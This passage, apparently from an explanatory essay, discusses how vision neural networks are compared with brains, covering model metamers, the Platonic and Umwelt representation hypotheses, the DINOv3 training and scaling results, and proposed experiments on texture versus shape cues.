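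Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the brain-to-network direction also has a weakness. Electrodes record from only a sample of an animal's neurons, so a feature that seems to exist only in the network may be present in neurons nobody recorded. Better mappings also cannot make up for uninformative images. For example, on the two intact bicycles and the cat, the feature-counter would look like an arrangement-reader in both directions.

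### Images that only a network recognises

Instead of choosing test images in advance, one can use a network to generate them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph $x_0$. They then started from random noise and changed the pixels of a new image $x$ to minimise

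$$\frac{\lVert F(x)-F(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert F(x_0)\rVert}$$

where $F$ is the activity at that stage. The result is a model metamer, an image that is physically different from the photograph but produces almost the same activity in the network. The method resembles texture synthesis, except that it matches the activity of every unit, including where each feature occurs, instead of a Gram matrix. Later stages of the network receive only this activity, so they respond in the same way too, and the network gives both images the same label.

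If a network discards the same information as human vision, people should also be able to recognise its metamers. The scrambled bicycle is a metamer of the intact one for the feature-counter. If a person could not name the scrambled bicycle, that would show that the feature-counter differs from human vision.

Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections, with about 20 people in each of two experiments. People assigned each image to one of 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise to people, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. The same was true of networks trained without labels. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers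 easier for people to recognise, but in every network tested, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

At the time of the experiments, the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. A network can therefore predict the brain's response to photographs very well and still give confident answers to images in which people see nothing. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a network that matches the brain on them may not match it on other images.

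The metamers that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between images that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network. Texture bias therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since most of these networks presumably share it.

Passing the metamer test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a network stage that discards almost no information will produce metamers that look like the original photograph. People will recognise them even if the network does not otherwise resemble human vision.

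### The case for universal representations

Many differently built networks predict brain activity about equally well. One explanation is that there is a single best way to represent the visible world, and capable systems tend to develop it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that AI models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They report that networks have become more alike over time, and that as vision models and language models grow, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.

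The hypothesis is mainly about AI models, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) considers what would follow if brains share the same representation. Models should then resemble brains more closely if they are larger, or if they are trained on more tasks or on several kinds of input.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what content vision models share. They showed 162 models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded activity in the layer just before the output. They broke each model's matrix of similarities between photographs down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number, and photographs with high numbers belong together, such as pictures of food.

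The researchers paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured the overlap within each pair:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{(a\cdot b)^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

If three photographs score 1, 1 and 0 on dimension $a$ and 1, 0 and 0 on dimension $b$, the overlap between the two dimensions is 1/2. A dimension's universality is its average overlap with its partners in all the other models, adjusted so that 0 is the level expected by chance.

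Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. For 1,059 of the dimensions, people then looked at the photographs that scored highest on each one. They found no clear theme for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Eighty per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of thing they showed, sometimes together with its appearance.

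Models with more universal dimensions also predicted activity in macaque IT better (a correlation of 0.74) and were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Architecture, model size and ImageNet accuracy had no reliable effect on universality. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so shared architecture does not explain this agreement, though it seems to in the language models.

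This is the best evidence for universality in vision so far, but some of the effects are small. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the odd one out 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. The correlations across models may also depend partly on 25 networks trained on narrow tasks such as removing noise from a picture. Those networks had low universality, so they would strengthen both correlations if they also predicted brains and behaviour poorly.

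The finding is also weak evidence about texture bias. A dimension that groups animals could depend on fur, on outlines or on both, and people cannot tell which from the grouped photographs alone. The less universal dimensions, which relate more to visual properties such as colour and texture, contributed just as much to the models' similarity matrices. A network and a brain could therefore share a category such as "animal" and still recognise animals by different cues.

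Other objections concern the idea of convergence itself. Mahner and colleagues summarise *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as finding that wider and deeper networks can get inflated similarity scores, and that what remains shared is mainly local structure, meaning which items are close neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If a unit becomes active whenever a cat appears, and every cat in the test images has fur, a correlation can't settle whether the unit represents cats, cat fur, or either one. Testing the unit on an image of a cat with elephant skin could at least rule out some of these answers.

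### The Umwelt reply

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains the same agreement differently. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. The paper proposes that systems develop similar representations when they face similar constraints, including their senses, surroundings, goals and energy supply. For a network, the constraints are its architecture, training images and objective.

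On this view, the networks in most studies agree with human brains because they learn from photographs that people took, often with categories that people named, and because engineers borrowed parts of their design from the visual system. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few features may be universal, and early edge filters are a good candidate. But they expect most agreement to be partial, with some systems sharing some representations.

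The two positions make different predictions about texture bias. If there is one best representation and people's use of shape is closer to it, texture bias is a sign of incomplete learning and should fade as networks grow and train on more data, whatever the other details of their training. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, texture bias is a reasonable solution to the ImageNet task. It should then last as long as the images and labels reward it, even in a very large network, and change when the images and labels change.

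The stylised-image experiment fits the Umwelt prediction, because it reversed the preference without making the network larger. Many large recent models classify images by shape more often, as the universal view predicts, but they usually also differ from older networks in their training data and objectives. A clean test would increase a network's size while keeping its training the same.

A strong version of universality predicts that species will see more alike as their visual systems become more capable, and that the remaining differences between them will be errors with little pattern. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that these differences will follow each animal's senses and way of life. Bosch and colleagues argue that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not see the world as a person does.

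Mice and treeshrews failed to use motion to find an object hidden in natural textures, while macaques and mouse lemurs succeeded. This split looks too orderly to be noise, but it separates primates from non-primates, so common ancestry explains it at least as well as a shared way of life does.

I think the Umwelt hypothesis fits the evidence on texture better, but partly because it is hard to refute. Its list of constraints is so long that one could find a relevant difference between almost any two systems after seeing the results. As an objection, it also applies to a stronger claim than Huh and colleagues need to make, since they describe a trend among AI models and discuss its limits and counterexamples. To be useful, the hypothesis has to predict which constraint matters and by how much.

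### Varying size, training and images separately

Most comparisons with the brain use ready-made networks that differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They used linear prediction to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes. They also used magnetic recordings from four people, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely.

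Training had the largest effect. In the biggest network, with 7 billion weights, the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. These averages include many parts of the brain that have little to do with vision, and the best-predicted voxel reached 0.45. The average score reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of training. Early visual areas reached the halfway point first and prefrontal areas last.

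Size mattered much less when the amount and type of training were the same:

| Network size | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| 21 million weights | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A network about 50 times as large gained only 0.011. The improvement was greater in higher areas than in V1 and V2. (The 0.09 for the biggest network is below every score in this table, so the two analyses probably averaged the data differently.)

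For the third factor, Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs of human surroundings, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like, and the network trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest score, even in V1.

These results give each hypothesis some support. The improvement from satellite and cell images suggests that very different pictures share statistics that lead to similar features, at least in early vision. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts the extra gain from ordinary photographs. But the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, so the networks trained on satellite or cell images had to process unfamiliar kinds of image. This could have lowered their scores even if they process their own kinds of image in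 a brain-like way. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help separate these explanations.

The study also used only one network for each type of image, so it cannot show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated. It did not measure texture bias, so it does not show whether the more brain-like networks relied more on shape.

### Tests of a shared mechanism

A network and an animal can respond alike simply because the same image statistics shaped both. To find out whether they also use the same mechanism, researchers need experiments in which different mechanisms would give different results.

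Images with conflicting cues are the simplest test, because they separate cues that usually occur together in natural photographs. The animal and the network should see the same images, and both cues must be easy to recognise, which was not always true of the original cue-conflict set. Scrambling images can similarly test whether a system uses the arrangement of features or only their presence, provided that the false edges it creates do not explain the result. If a pigeon and a network both chose fur over outline, this would show a shared preference and rule out many models of the pigeon. The preference could still have different causes, such as stronger texture signals in one system and the readout in the other.

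Shared errors are better evidence of a likeness than shared correct answers. Suppose an animal and a network choose among 16 categories and are both wrong on the same 30 images. If their errors were random, they would give the same wrong answer on about two of the images, since each has 15 wrong answers to choose from. Twenty identical errors would need another explanation, but the images themselves might be the cause, since a blurry wolf looks like a dog to almost any system. A better test uses images on which two candidate networks make different errors and checks which network's errors the animal shares. Bosch and colleagues also recommend selecting images that separate models, and one of the rat studies used a network to choose image pairs for a similar reason.

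Researchers can test which signals a system uses by intervening on its units. In the bicycle example, silencing the units that detect wheels would impair both systems, while silencing those that detect a frame between two wheels would impair only the one that uses the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues ran a similar test on DINOv2. When they restricted the exchange of information between patches, its anagram score fell.

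An experimenter could temporarily silence a texture-preferring patch of a macaque's IT, and then a neighbouring shape-preferring patch, while the animal sorts cue-conflict images. A network proposed as a model of this process should predict, before the experiment, how each intervention will change the animal's choices. Storrs, Mahner, Raugel and their colleagues compared recorded activity without altering it, so their results can't show which of the shared signals affect behaviour.

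Researchers can also change what both systems learn from, as they did for networks with stylised images. In an equivalent animal experiment, they could raise chicks or rats among objects that keep their shapes but often change their surfaces, and raise a control group among objects that keep both. If texture preference comes from learning which cues are reliable, it should weaken in the first group, and weaken more the more often the surfaces change. Researchers could predict the size of this effect by training a network on images recorded in the animals' enclosure.

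A clear change in the animals would support the idea that the preference depends on experience in both animals and networks, though animal brains might still learn by a different rule than networks do. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because evolution might have fixed the preference before birth, or the animals might have needed different or more experience.
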